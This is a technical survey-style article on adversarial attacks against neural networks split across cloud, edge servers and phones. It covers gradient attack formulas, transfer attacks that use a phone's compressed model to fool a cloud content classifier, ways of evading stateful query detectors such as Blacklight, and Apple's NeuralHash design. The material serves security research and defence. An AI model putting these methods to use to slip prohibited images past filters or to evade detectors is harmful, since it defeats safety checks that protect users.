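# Adversarial attacks on deep learning divided among cloud, edge servers and end devices

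## How deep learning is divided among cloud, edge servers and end devices

Deep learning trains neural networks to recognise images, transcribe speech or write text. A neural network is a layered function with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Services that use one often divide its work between an end device, such as the user's phone, camera or car, and the cloud, a remote data centre. Sometimes an edge server, a computer between the two, does part of the work. An adversarial attack is a deliberate attempt to make the network err, to copy it, or to recover private data from it. The attacker may start with a copy of the model or with the traffic between two halves of the network, depending largely on how the work is divided.

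### The three tiers

The cloud is the provider's remote data centre, which users reach only through a network interface. Edge servers are computers near the end devices, for example at a base station or in a factory, and each serves many devices. End devices are the phones, cameras, sensors, cars and microcontrollers held by users or owners. Chinese authors call this tier the terminal. Many English-language papers use the word "edge" loosely and call a phone an "edge device", so a title about attacks "at the edge" may refer to attacks on phones, with no edge server involved.

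Computing power falls steeply from the cloud to the device. *A Survey on Cloud-Edge-Terminal Collaborative Intelligence in AIoT Networks* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a cloud that trains large models and archives data, edge servers that answer quickly because they are close to the devices, and devices whose memory, processor and battery limit them to collecting data and light processing. The survey justifies edge servers by adding travel time to computing time. In an invented example, the cloud needs 10 milliseconds to compute and 80 for the data to travel, while an edge server needs 25 and 10. The edge server answers in 35 milliseconds and the cloud in 90, even though the edge server computes more slowly.

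Physical exposure increases from the cloud to the end devices. Sen and Dasgupta (2026), in *Trustworthy Edge AI*, contrast servers in hardened data centres with machines in industrial plants, public spaces and remote sites, where an intruder can tamper with the hardware, extract keys or install altered firmware. Different parties also control each part of the system. A third-party company usually runs the cloud, a network operator or a factory might run the edge server, and the end device belongs to somebody who can take it apart in their own time.

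Which of these parties counts as the adversary depends on what needs protecting. *Latency-Optimal Adaptive Split Inference for Privacy-Preserving Cloud-Edge-End Collaboration* (2026) treats the end device as trusted and both kinds of server as "honest-but-curious", meaning that they follow the protocol but try to work out the user's data from what they receive. Its design therefore keeps the decryption key on the device, so that the edge server and the cloud gain nothing by pooling their encrypted data. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a systematic account of AI that runs on phones, is instead concerned with protecting the developer's model, which is out of the developer's control once it ships to a phone. Both positions are reasonable, but a defence built for one can be useless for the other.

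### Five ways to divide the work

Wu and colleagues explain that deep learning is divided among the cloud, edge servers and end devices because devices produce more data than they can process, and sending all of it to the cloud takes too long, strains the network and exposes private information.

In the simplest arrangement, the device and the cloud run separate networks. A translation app, for example, uses a small model on the phone to translate menus when there is no signal, and a larger model in the cloud when there is. One company may still have trained both networks for the same task and on much the same data.

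In other products the device carries a compressed copy of the cloud model. *A Tale of Two Models* (Hao, Awatramani and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a security camera that recognises faces. In the usual life cycle it describes, engineers train a network on powerful servers, shrink it, and send it to phones and cameras. They keep the original as the reference version for validation and debugging. The most common way to shrink a model is quantization, which stores its numbers with fewer bits. If the weights lie between −1 and 1, then 8 bits allow 256 evenly spaced values about 0.008 apart, and 4 bits allow only 16, about 0.13 apart. Each weight is rounded to the nearest of these values. Averaged over many images, the loss of accuracy is modest. In the paper's tests, the 8-bit versions of three standard vision models kept at least 96% of the accuracy of the full-precision originals.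 Engineers also prune models, by setting unimportant weights to zero, or distil them, by training a small network to match the outputs of a large one.

A third possibility, called split inference, is to cut one network in two. A video doorbell could run the first few layers on its own chip and send the resulting numbers, called intermediate features, to a server that runs the remaining layers and returns the answer. *A Privacy Study of Sparse Collaborative Inference* (2026) cites two early systems. Neurosurgeon, by Kang and colleagues, divides the work between a mobile device and the cloud, while a design by Teerapittayanon, McDanel and Kung distributes a network over all three tiers. According to *How Breakable Is Privacy* (2025), the provider normally trains the whole network in the cloud on centralised data, then cuts it and installs the front part on the device. The picture never leaves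 the doorbell, but the features of shallow layers retain much of the information in it, and an eavesdropper or a curious server may be able to rebuild the picture from them.

A smart speaker might handle "set a timer for ten minutes" on its own and forward a long, mumbled question to a bigger model. Such systems typically use a threshold to identify hard inputs. The device answers if the local model's highest probability for any answer is at least, say, 0.9, and otherwise sends the input on. This reduces delay and saves money as long as most inputs are easy, but whoever shapes the input can influence where the computation runs.

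Joint training divides the training of a model among devices without changing where the model makes its predictions. A familiar example is a phone keyboard that suggests the next word. In federated learning, the standard form of joint training, a server sends the current model to many phones, and each phone improves it using its owner's typing. The phones return only their changes to the weights, which the server combines into a new model for everyone. Sen and Dasgupta point out that the server cannot see the local data, which makes it hard to distinguish an unusual user from a malicious one.

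Products can combine these arrangements. For example, a keyboard model might be quantized, jointly trained and backed by a larger model in the cloud, which would expose it to the attacks on each arrangement.

### Adversarial examples and the mathematics behind them

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has changed slightly and on purpose so that a model gives a wrong output. To state this exactly, let x be the input, y its correct label and θ the model's weights. The loss L(θ, x, y) is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The attacker looks for a change δ that solves

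maximize L(θ, x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

where ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single input value (one pixel, for instance) and ε is the permitted maximum. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the constraint more generally as a set S of allowed changes. The set is supposed to capture "looks the same to a person". A cap on each pixel is a convenient stand-in for that and a rather crude one, and they themselves call for better notions of similarity.

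A linear score shows why small input changes can have a large effect. Take three inputs with weights (1, −2, 3) and let each input change by at most 0.1. To raise the score, the attacker moves each input in the direction of its weight's sign, so the change is δ = (0.1, −0.1, 0.1). The score rises by 0.1 × 1 + (−0.1) × (−2) + 0.1 × 3 = 0.6, which is the bound times the sum of the absolute weights. Suppose the input is (0.5, 0.6, 0.3) and a positive score means "cat". The original score is 0.5 − 1.2 + 0.9 = 0.2. Reversing the signs of δ lowers it by 0.6 to −0.4, so the input is no longer classified as "cat".

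Small changes to the inputs have a larger combined effect when there are more inputs. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) observed in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that changing each of n inputs by at most ε can move the score by εmn, where m is the average size of the weights. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, n is 150,528. Random noise of the same size moves the score much less, because its positive and negative effects cancel on average.

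For a neural network, the gradient ∇ₓL plays the part of the weights: it gives the rate at which the loss changes as each input changes. Treat the loss as linear near x, apply the same reasoning, and the result is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The fast gradient sign method needs one gradient computation. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" reports a test on handwritten digits from MNIST with ε, the size of the change to each pixel, set to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. One network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

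*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), which introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), concluded that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions. The arithmetic holds for a truly linear model, and the attack works on deep networks, but a later test contradicted the assumption that deep networks are close to linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its FGSM version did not lie in the same linear region of a network, and that the network was markedly less linear in the FGSM direction than in a random one.

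If the loss bends, several short steps should beat one long one. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, repeats the gradient-sign step with a smaller step size α, and after each step it pulls the input back inside the permitted range (the operation Π):

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) )

Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images. The runs ended at many different points, but their final losses were nearly the same, with no extreme outliers, so they conjectured that no attack using only gradients will do much better than PGD. The experiments support this but don't prove it, as they acknowledge, because an isolated input with a much higher loss could still exist.

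The same formula yields a defence. Adversarial training chooses the weights that do best against the worst permitted change:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where E is the average over the data. In practice the engineers attack each batch of training examples with PGD and then update the weights on the attacked versions. Goodfellow and colleagues had tried a cheaper form with FGSM in 2014 and cut the error on FGSM digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. With PGD, the 2017 networks of Mądry and colleagues classified more than 89% of attacked digits correctly, but only 46% of attacked images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

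They also found that a network needs considerably more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify ordinary images, which is a problem for small hardware. Hao and colleagues (2022) noted that operators typically apply adversarial training only to full-precision models on powerful servers because it requires so much computation. Researchers have since begun to study this conflict directly. In *Adaptive robust optimization method based on structured pruning and adversarial training*, Cao, Yang and colleagues (2025) iteratively combine adversarial training with pruning, because conventionally pruned networks resist attacks poorly. Sen and Dasgupta (2026) still name adversarial training as the countermeasure to altered inputs.

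### What an attacker can know, query and copy

FGSM and PGD both need the gradient, so the attacker needs white-box access, which means having the model's weights. Storing a model on a phone comes close to giving the attacker this access. But *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) explains that many mobile frameworks, including TensorFlow Lite, compile a model into a form that only runs forwards and lacks back-propagation, the procedure that computes gradients. The attacker then has to reconstruct the original model from optimised binary code.

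An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs to a model and see its outputs, as with a model behind a cloud interface. The attacker can still estimate the gradient by changing the input slightly and observing how the score changes, but each estimate requires queries, which the provider can count, charge for or block.

Transfer, in which an adversarial example made on one model also fools another, saves most of that work. In the 2014 experiments, FGSM digits computed on an ordinary network caused 19.6% errors on the adversarially trained one, slightly more than the 17.9% from digits computed on that network itself. Digits computed on the adversarially trained network caused 40.9% errors on the ordinary one. In 2022, Hao and colleagues found that PGD images aimed at a quantized network also fooled its full-precision original. Transfer is the central worry for a divided service because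 an attacker can study the device's model in private, and the cloud often holds a closely related one.

Model extraction means taking a model's weights, or making a close imitation of the model, without permission. Huang and colleagues distinguish attackers who find the model in an app's files, those who copy it from memory while the app runs, and those who infer it from side channels (traces such as timing). If none of these methods is possible, an attacker can query the model many times and train an imitation on its answers.

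The main hardware defence against extraction is the trusted execution environment, such as ARM TrustZone or Intel SGX. This is an isolated part of a processor meant to keep code and data secret from the rest of the machine and the machine's owner. A developer can run the whole model inside it or only selected layers, leaving the rest unprotected. Sen and Dasgupta add that isolation slows computation, that some side channels still leak information, and that many microcontrollers lack full support for it. Isolation also doesn't stop adversarial examples, because the protected model still processes the attacker's input as usual.

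### The 2022 survey and its successors

The subject got its name from a Chinese survey, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses Against Deep Learning Under the Cloud-Edge-Terminal Scenes* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2022). The survey reviews the main methods for generating attacks and sorts attacks and defences by whether they concern large networks or the lightweight ones that run on embedded hardware. It groups defences into three kinds: adversarial training; regularization, which adds a penalty to the training objective to keep the model's behaviour stable; and changes to the model's structure. Four of the survey's five authors later worked on the pruning method of Cao and colleagues.

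A model's size is a sensible proxy for where it runs, since lightweight models are made mainly for small hardware. Size is less useful for understanding attacks on data sent between tiers, because a split network can be large or small and its weak point is the cable or radio link between its parts.

The broad surveys of 2025 treat the division mainly as an engineering problem. *Edge-Cloud Collaborative Computing on Distributed Intelligence and Model Optimization* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2025) covers model compression, model partitioning and resource allocation between the tiers, with security as one topic among many. Wu and colleagues cover all three tiers and criticize many earlier surveys for covering only two and overlooking the end device as an active participant.

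The reviews of 2026 focus mainly on security, but they cover only the device. Tsiatsikas and colleagues searched the literature of 2019 to 2025 and, by their selection table, kept 17 papers on attacks and 44 on defences (their introduction gives a total of 71 instead of 61). About a third of the attack papers concern adversarial examples. None of the defence papers do, and half of them protect the model against theft. The gap is probably real but somewhat smaller than it appears from these counts, because the search terms for defences included trusted execution, obfuscation and differential privacy but neither "robustness" nor "adversarial training", and the review accepted only papers in English, which rules out the work of Cao and colleagues. It also excluded federated learning and purely server-side processing.

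Huang and colleagues sort attackers by whether they control the input, the stored model or the running computation. Besides adversarial examples and theft, they cover backdoors (hidden behaviour that appears only under a condition the attacker chose), tampering with weights, and inputs that drain the battery or slow the device. They group defences into obfuscation, authorization, trusted execution environments and watermarking. All four protect the model as property, much as Tsiatsikas and colleagues found, and none trains it to resist altered inputs. Huang and colleagues also warn that many published attacks rely on strong assumptions about how an app is deployed, so attacks that often succeed in the laboratory may not do so on a shop-bought phone.

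Sorting the attacks by tier and link instead shows those on devices, servers and the traffic between them together. The table lists each of nine documented cases under the tier or link where the attacker first gains a foothold.

| Tier or link | What an attacker can hold or touch | Cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| End device | The input, the stored model, and the weights and features in memory | A phone's model used against its larger cloud version; Apple's NeuralHash; one extracted model reused against many devices; images that fool only the compressed model |
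| Link from end device to edge server or cloud | Features, model updates, and the choice whether to send an input at all | Altered features from devices and vehicles; attacks on the choice between local and cloud computing; poisoned updates in joint training |
| Edge server, or a cloud server in the same role | The features and updates that devices send, and the server's part of the model | Private inputs reconstructed from a split network |
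| Link from edge server to cloud | Forwarded features and combined updates | None of the nine starts here |
| Cloud | From outside, only queries and answers; for a supplier or insider, the full-precision model before compression | Backdoors that appear only after compression |

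## Using a phone's model to attack its larger version in the cloud

Companies that host photos run classifiers on their servers to block prohibited images. An attacker trying to get such an image past the classifier can only upload it and see whether the classifier accepts it. If the company then puts a small version of the classifier on phones, to save bandwidth and keep private photos off its servers, the attacker can take the small model off a phone, study it at leisure and use it to prepare images for the large one. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2022), in *Publishing Efficient On-device Models Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*, measured how much this helps the attacker.

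They state the problem as two games. In Game A, the provider trains a server model and lets the attacker send queries to it. The attacker takes an ordinary image, alters it within a permitted bound, and wins if the server model misclassifies it. The cost is the number of queries. Game B adds one step: the provider also makes a small model for devices, and the attacker gets its weights. The attacker still has to fool the server model, and only queries to the server count towards the cost. The vulnerability increase is

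Pr[attacker wins Game B] − Pr[attacker wins Game A]

If the attacker fools the server on 30% of images without the device model and on 90% with it, the increase is 60 percentage points. When the two success rates are close, Hong and colleagues compare the numbers of queries instead.

For this, the provider only has to avoid making the server model easier to attack by publishing the small one, and doesn't have to make the server model robust. The provider could solve the problem completely by training the device model from scratch, with different data, a different architecture and different settings, because the attacker would then gain nothing that they could not have built alone. But the provider would have to maintain separate data, architectures and settings for the two models, and a small model trained from scratch is often less accurate than one derived from a large model.

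### How the small model guides the queries

An attacker without the server's weights can measure the gradient by changing each input slightly and seeing how the score changes. The linear score with weights (1, −2, 3) gave 0.2 for the input (0.5, 0.6, 0.3). Raising the first input by 0.01 lifts the score to 0.21, so the slope for that input is 1. Raising the second by 0.01 instead lowers the score to 0.18, so its slope is −2. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, and measuring the score with each one raised and then lowered takes 6,144 queries for a single gradient.

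Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior*, describe a standard shortcut. The attacker nudges all the inputs at once in a random direction u and records how much the loss L changes, which shows how far u agrees with the gradient. Averaging over q such directions gives an estimate:

ĝ = (1/q) · Σᵢ [(L(x + σuᵢ) − L(x)) / σ] · uᵢ

where σ is the size of the nudge. The attacker then runs PGD with ĝ in place of the true gradient. The trouble is that a random direction among 3,072 dimensions is almost at right angles to the gradient. The cosine similarity between two directions is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles, and here it is typically about √(1/3072), or 0.018. Each query therefore reveals very little.

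The improved method of Cheng and colleagues, called P-RGF, uses a surrogate, meaning a model that the attacker does hold. Let v be the direction of the surrogate's gradient. P-RGF replaces each random direction with one that leans towards v:

u = √λ · v + √(1 − λ) · w

where w is a random direction at right angles to v, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how far u leans. The attacker spends a few queries estimating α, the cosine similarity between v and the server's true gradient, and a formula then gives the best λ.

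When α² is at least (2q − 1)/(D + 2q − 2), where D is the number of inputs, the best λ is 1, which means the attacker should follow the surrogate's gradient alone and skip the random probes. For D = 3,072 and q = 10, the threshold is an α of about 0.08, so even a loosely related surrogate is more useful than ten random probes. If the surrogate's gradient is nearly the same as the server's, the attacker does almost as well as with white-box access.

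### How much the small model is worth

Hong and colleagues tested 19 pairs of server and device models on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 categories. They made the device models in six ways:

- quantization to 8 bits
- pruning, usually of about half the weights
- distillation
- an architecture found by automated search (NASNet)
- an architecture that engineers designed to be small (MobileNetV2 or SqueezeNet)
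- a "once-for-all" network, from which an engineer can cut smaller networks without further training

Each attack altered 1,000 test images by at most 8/255 per pixel value, or eight of the 256 brightness levels. P-RGF could send at most 4,000 queries per image. The researchers also ran FGSM and a ten-step PGD on the device model alone and sent the finished images to the server to test pure transfer.

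They score transfer with the relative fooling rate, or RFR:

RFR = (A_clean − A_device) / (A_clean − A_server)

A_clean is the server model's accuracy on unaltered images, A_device is its accuracy on adversarial examples made on the device model, and A_server is its accuracy on adversarial examples made with full access to the server model. If these are 90%, 30% and 10%, the RFR is (90 − 30)/(90 − 10) = 0.75, so the attacker causes three quarters of the drop in accuracy that a white-box attacker could cause.

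The table gives the results for CIFAR-10, where the server ran a ResNet50, a standard image classifier, with 91% accuracy.

| What the attacker holds | RFR with PGD | Average queries with P-RGF | Images fooled with P-RGF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No surrogate | – | 3,047 | 28% |
| A new ResNet50, trained from scratch | 0.66 | 864 | 82% |
| 8-bit quantized copy | 1.00 | 14 | 100% |
| Pruned copy | 1.00 | 15 | 100% |
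| Distilled ResNet18 | 0.70 | 752 | 85% |
| Distilled NASNet | 0.40 | 1,713 | 62% |
| NASNet, trained from scratch | 0.46 | 1,486 | 67% |
| MobileNetV2, trained from scratch | 0.72 | 656 | 87% |
| SqueezeNet, trained from scratch | 0.45 | 1,508 | 67% |

With a quantized copy, the attack needed 14 queries, the same number as with the server model itself. P-RGF sends queries in batches of ten, so 14 is barely more than one batch. The pattern was the same for quantization on ImageNet (12 queries, 100% success). With networks cut from a once-for-all model, the attack needed 22 to 122 queries and fooled the full network on at least 98% of images. The results for pruning on ImageNet are less clear. In the main results, attacks using the pruned models had an RFR of 0.77 and needed about 600 queries, with wide variation between runs, but in a later test, attacks using the undefended pruned model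 had an RFR of 1.00 and needed 12 queries.

The averages appear to count every failed attack as 4,000 queries. With no surrogate, attacks on 72% of images failed, which would account for 2,880 of the 3,047 average queries. The successful attacks would then have taken about 600 queries each, presumably on the easiest images. So the quantized copy cut the queries needed for those attacks by a factor of roughly 40 and made the rest possible, rather than cutting the queries for every attack by a factor of 200.

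The choice of baseline matters more. By the definition above, the quantized copy increases vulnerability by 72 percentage points, from 28% to 100%. But an attacker who trained a new ResNet50 fooled the server on 82% of images. Against that baseline, publishing the copy adds only 18 points, although it still cuts the average number of queries from 864 to 14. CIFAR-10 is public, whereas someone attacking a commercial filter usually lacks the provider's training data, so the increase there is probably between 18 and 72 points.

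Hong and colleagues explain the differences between compression methods by gradient similarity. They computed the loss gradients of the server model and each device model on the same images and took their cosine similarity. If the gradients point the same way, a change to an image that raises one model's loss also raises the other's. Quantized and pruned copies had the most similar gradients, and similarity predicted how easy the attack would be. Comparing the models' internal activations worked less well, because two networks can learn the same features but store them in a different order.

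The easiest ways to make a device model are therefore the riskiest, since quantization and pruning need no new training and keep the server's weights nearly intact. Ordinary further training doesn't help much. After the researchers trained a copy of the CIFAR-10 model for another 200 passes through the data, the attack needed an average of 70 queries instead of 20, and PGD images still transferred almost perfectly.

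### Tests on Amazon and Google services

Hong and colleagues also tried two commercial services that gave customers a cloud model and a matching device model. Amazon SageMaker Edge released device models that were functionally identical to the server versions apart from quantization and different software libraries. Both transfer and query attacks succeeded almost every time, with fewer than 20 queries.

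Google's AutoML was much harder to attack. Its device model came in the TensorFlow Lite format, which runs a model but doesn't compute gradients, so the researchers assumed that an attacker could recover the weights and build an approximate copy. FGSM images made with that copy reached an RFR of 0.14, compared with 0.03 to 0.05 for unrelated surrogates. PGD images made with it reached 0.10, no better than those made with unrelated surrogates. The query attack fooled the cloud model on 20% of images when it used the copy, compared with 23% with no surrogate and 35% with an ordinary SqueezeNet.

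Hong and colleagues mainly blame the low PGD scores on rounding, which could remove small changes because Google's cloud accepted only images with whole-number pixel values. Rounding should spoil gradient estimates, because a probe smaller than half a brightness level disappears. It explains the poor transfer less well, since a change of the full permitted size is eight whole levels. Other possible causes are that the cloud returned only the predicted class, that the copy of the device model was approximate, and that Google's two models may have been unlike each other. The test can't separate these causes, but it shows that a matching device model doesn't guarantee success against a real service.

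### Making the two models less alike

If similar gradients cause the problem, the provider can train the device model to have different ones. Hong and colleagues call this similarity-unpairing. They fine-tune the device model, typically for 10 to 30 passes through the data, on the usual classification loss plus a penalty:

L_total = L_class + c · mean[cos(∇ₓL_server, ∇ₓL_device)]

The first term keeps the answers correct, the second pushes the gradients apart, and c sets the balance between them.

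When the penalty was applied to a full-size CIFAR-10 model with c = 1, accuracy stayed at 91% and P-RGF fooled the server on only 15% of images. An attacker with no surrogate succeeded on 28%, so a sensible attacker would discard the device model and train their own. With c = 10, accuracy fell to 72% and the attack became effective again, succeeding on 97% of images.

Full-size models don't fit on phones, though, and compressing them interferes with the defence. Fine-tuning and then quantizing cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91% to 68%. Doing both at once cut it to 47%, because the 8-bit and 32-bit versions of the same weights can hardly both stay accurate if their gradients are very different. Compressing first and fine-tuning last was usually the best order, and the table gives its results. Each cell shows the figure before and after the defence.

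| Device model | Accuracy | RFR with PGD | Average queries | Images fooled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, quantized | 91% → 91% | 1.00 → 0.31 | 14 → 1,132 | 100% → 74% |
| CIFAR-10, pruned | 88% → 91% | 1.00 → 0.46 | 20 → 881 | 100% → 81% |
| CIFAR-10, distilled ResNet18 | 88% → 84% | 0.70 → 0.37 | 752 → 2,337 | 85% → 43% |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2 | 93% → 92% | 0.76 → 0.35 | 580 → 1,173 | 89% → 75% |
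| CIFAR-10, SqueezeNet | 89% → 87% | 0.47 → 0.43 | 1,547 → 1,345 | 67% → 73% |
| ImageNet, quantized | 76% → 73% | 1.00 → 0.91 | 13 → 240 | 100% → 97% |
| ImageNet, pruned | 73% → 74% | 1.00 → 0.99 | 12 → 64 | 100% → 98% |

For quantized and pruned models on CIFAR-10, the defence leaves the attacker about as well off as they would be with their own ResNet50. On ImageNet, which is closer to real photographs, it only slows the attack, which still succeeds on 97% of the images and takes a modest 240 queries. Hong and colleagues think that higher learning rates or longer training would close this gap. But after they trained a full-size ImageNet model for 25 passes, the RFR for PGD was still about 0.9 and the attack took around 170 queries.

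They also leave other risks open. Providers update their models, and nobody had tested whether a series of slightly different device models reveals more than a single model does. An attack designed with the defence in mind might also get around it.

An alternative is adversarial training of the server model, which made the server harder to attack but lowered its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91% to 80%. Publishing the quantized copy still nearly tripled the attacker's success rate. An attacker with no surrogate fooled the server on 23% of images, while one with the copy fooled it on 64%, using an average of about 1,475 queries.

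### Defences at the cloud

A provider that has already shipped a copy can't recall it from every phone, so the remaining defences are on the server. One is to check the cloud model's answers with a second model that never leaves the server.

Rate limits are the simplest defense. If a service allows 100 queries a day, an attack that needs 3,047 queries per image takes a month per attempt, and most attempts fail, whereas an attack that needs 14 queries can finish seven images a day. Attackers can also open more accounts, which makes a per-account limit even less effective.

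The provider can also hide the confidence scores and return only the predicted class. The original P-RGF needs the scores to compute a loss, but other attacks need only the class. They find a point where the prediction flips between two classes, change the image slightly in random directions around it, and estimate the gradient from which changes alter the prediction. This takes more queries, up to tens of thousands according to *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026). Researchers keep reducing the number of queries needed, and *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) tests one such attack on commercial services. Hiding the scores does not protect against pure transfer, because the attacker does all the computing on the device model and needs no answer from the server.

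A more ambitious defence looks for the attack in the stream of queries. Every query attack sends many nearly identical images, which ordinary users rarely do. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) uses this fact to detect attacks. It rounds the pixel values coarsely, arranges them in one long row, and slides a window of 20 or 50 numbers along it. It turns the contents of each window into a hash, a short code that an attacker can't reverse, and keeps 50 of the codes as the image's fingerprint. A slightly altered image leaves most windows unchanged, so most of its 50 codes match the earlier ones and the server refuses to answer.

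Blacklight compares each query with those of all users, which matters because banning one account does little to stop an attacker who has others. In the 2020 tests, it detected four of the five attacks after two to six queries on average, and the fifth after fewer than 40. None of the attacks succeeded, because it kept rejecting matching queries.

Three years later, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) showed in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* that refusals help the attacker, because each one reveals that two images were too alike. Their method, OARS, uses early refusals to learn how far apart successive images must be, then chooses images just different enough to pass and replaces any that the server still refuses. They added OARS to six existing attacks and tested them on four detectors, including Blacklight. With the detectors running throughout, the best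 versions raised the success rate from almost 0% to almost 100%.

The contest has continued. The 2026 paper on label-only attacks includes a randomized version that evades Blacklight, although Blacklight caught the competing attacks at least 95% of the time. Lee and colleagues evaded it more cheaply than OARS does, with small random changes spread over the whole image so that the fingerprints no longer matched. They also found that it bothers honest users. On a mixture of attacks, ImageNet photographs and stills from surveillance cameras, Blacklight's default settings gave a false-positive rate of 42%, mostly because consecutive stills look alike. (They define this rate in two different ways, so the figure is better for comparing detectors than for predicting complaints.)

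Their own detector adds a second check. After grouping similar queries, using random rounding that is hard for an attacker to predict, it tests whether the model's confidence drifts over the sequence. Confidence drifts when someone adjusts each image based on the model's last answer, but not when the images are stills from a camera. On the same ImageNet mixture, the detector caught essentially all the attack queries with a false-positive rate of 6%, and they report that it withstood OARS.

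None of these detectors is very well suited to attacks that use a published device model. The new one needs at least 15 similar queries before its second check begins, and on average it identified an attack within 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet. P-RGF with a quantized copy took 14 and 12 queries. These figures come from different experiments, but they suggest that the attack would often finish before the detector reacted. Blacklight is in principle fast enough to interrupt it. In a pure transfer attack, however, the attacker sends only one finished image, so there are no earlier queries to match. Li and colleagues set such attacks aside in 2020, partly because their success rates were low, and recommended combining Blacklight with a form of adversarial training against them. A quantized copy with an RFR of 1.00 undermines the assumption that transfer attacks rarely succeed.

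### Whether the 2022 result still holds

Before 2022, attackers struggled to find a suitable surrogate model. Goodman, Xin and colleagues (2020), in *Attacking and Defending Machine Learning Applications of Public Cloud*, called it "a matter of luck" to find an open model that matched a commercial service. They trained imitations instead, and reported success rates above 90% against image services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Clarifai. If a provider publishes a compressed copy of its server model, attackers can use that copy as the surrogate.

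Later work found similar transfer from more heavily compressed models. In *Quantization Aware Attack*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2023) made adversarial examples on ImageNet models with only 2 bits per weight, and these fooled the 32-bit originals 87% to 92% of the time. They allowed changes of up to 16/255, twice the bound that Hong and colleagues used. Their figures also suggest that having a compressed version of the target helps the attacker less as the number of bits falls, and hardly at all at 2 bits with changes this large. Examples from a 2-bit ResNet-18 fooled the 32-bit ResNet-18 on 91.8% of images, while examples from a different network, a 32-bit ResNet-34, fooled it on 89.7%.

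Nobody seems to have repeated the 2022 experiment on the pairs of models that companies shipped in 2025 and 2026, so its relevance to them has to be inferred. The result very probably still holds for an image classifier whose 8-bit copy runs on phones, because the attack depends on the two models having nearly the same gradients, and rounding weights to 8 bits changes the gradients very little. The attack was already much weaker in 2022 when the small model was trained separately from the large one, and it was weaker still in the AutoML test. Hong and colleagues thought their approach would extend to text classifiers, but they tested it only on images.

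They advised providers to consider any server model insecure after releasing an efficient version of it. This advice is sound for quantized copies and for networks taken from a once-for-all model, but probably too strict for a small network with its own architecture and training, which helped attackers little more than a model they could have built themselves.

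## Apple's NeuralHash: a model on the phone and a secret check on the server

A provider that puts a model on phones can keep a second, different model on its servers and act only when the two agree. Apple planned such a system in 2021 to find child sexual abuse material in photos that customers upload to iCloud Photos. Within two weeks of the announcement, outsiders had extracted the phone's model, NeuralHash, and fooled it. Apple replied that a secret second model on its servers would catch such errors. Apple later cancelled the plan.

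### From photograph to match

A picture's cryptographic hash (a short code computed from the file) changes completely if one pixel changes, so it can't be used to recognise a resized copy. A perceptual hash should stay the same as long as the picture looks the same to a person.

*Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2021) describes the two steps NeuralHash uses to compute a picture's code. First, a small neural network with 1.8 million weights turns the picture into 128 numbers that represent its visual features. Apple trained the network to give similar numbers for a picture and an altered copy, and dissimilar numbers for different pictures. Second, NeuralHash multiplies the 128 numbers by a fixed matrix to get 96 scores, then turns each positive score into a 1 and each negative score into a 0.

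Suppose a picture had only two features, (2, −1), and the matrix had three rows, (1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, 2). The scores are 1, 3 and −4, so the hash is 110. A slightly different picture with features (1.9, −0.8) has scores of 1.1, 2.7 and −3.5, so its hash is the same.

*Security Threat Model Review of Apple's Child Safety Features* (Apple, 2021) describes the rest of the design. Each phone would carry an encrypted list of hashes of known illegal images. Child safety organisations would supply the hashes because Apple is not allowed to possess such images, and Apple would use only hashes submitted by at least two organisations under different governments. When somebody uploaded a photo, the phone would compare the photo's NeuralHash with the list in encrypted form. It would then attach a "safety voucher" containing the encrypted result and a low-resolution copy of the photo.

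The phone could not determine whether a photo had matched, and Apple's servers could do so only after the account passed a threshold, initially 30 matches. This relies on threshold secret sharing, according to Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children Technology Summary*. In the technique's usual form, each match supplies one point on a hidden curve, and the decryption key can be computed only when there are enough points to define the whole curve. A straight line requires two points, and a more complicated curve can require 30.

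Once an account passed the threshold, the servers could open only the vouchers of its matching photos. A second perceptual hash, independent of NeuralHash, would then compare the low-resolution copies with the database. Apple included it to reject harmless images altered to cause false NeuralHash matches. If the second hash also matched, human reviewers would look at the copies. They would disable the account and report it only if they saw illegal material. In the United States, the report would go to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC).

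Apple put NeuralHash, the threshold and the matching code in the operating system, partly so that outside researchers could inspect them and confirm that phones compared photos with the list and nothing else. But attackers could inspect them too, so Apple needed another check that attackers couldn't inspect.

### Why 30 chance matches are practically impossible

Apple compared 100 million ordinary photographs with hashes from NCMEC's collection and found 3 false matches. A test on about 500,000 pornographic images of adults found none. To set the threshold, Apple assumed a worse rate of one false match per million photographs. (It called this a margin of two orders of magnitude, but going from 3 in 100 million to 1 in a million is a factor of 33.)

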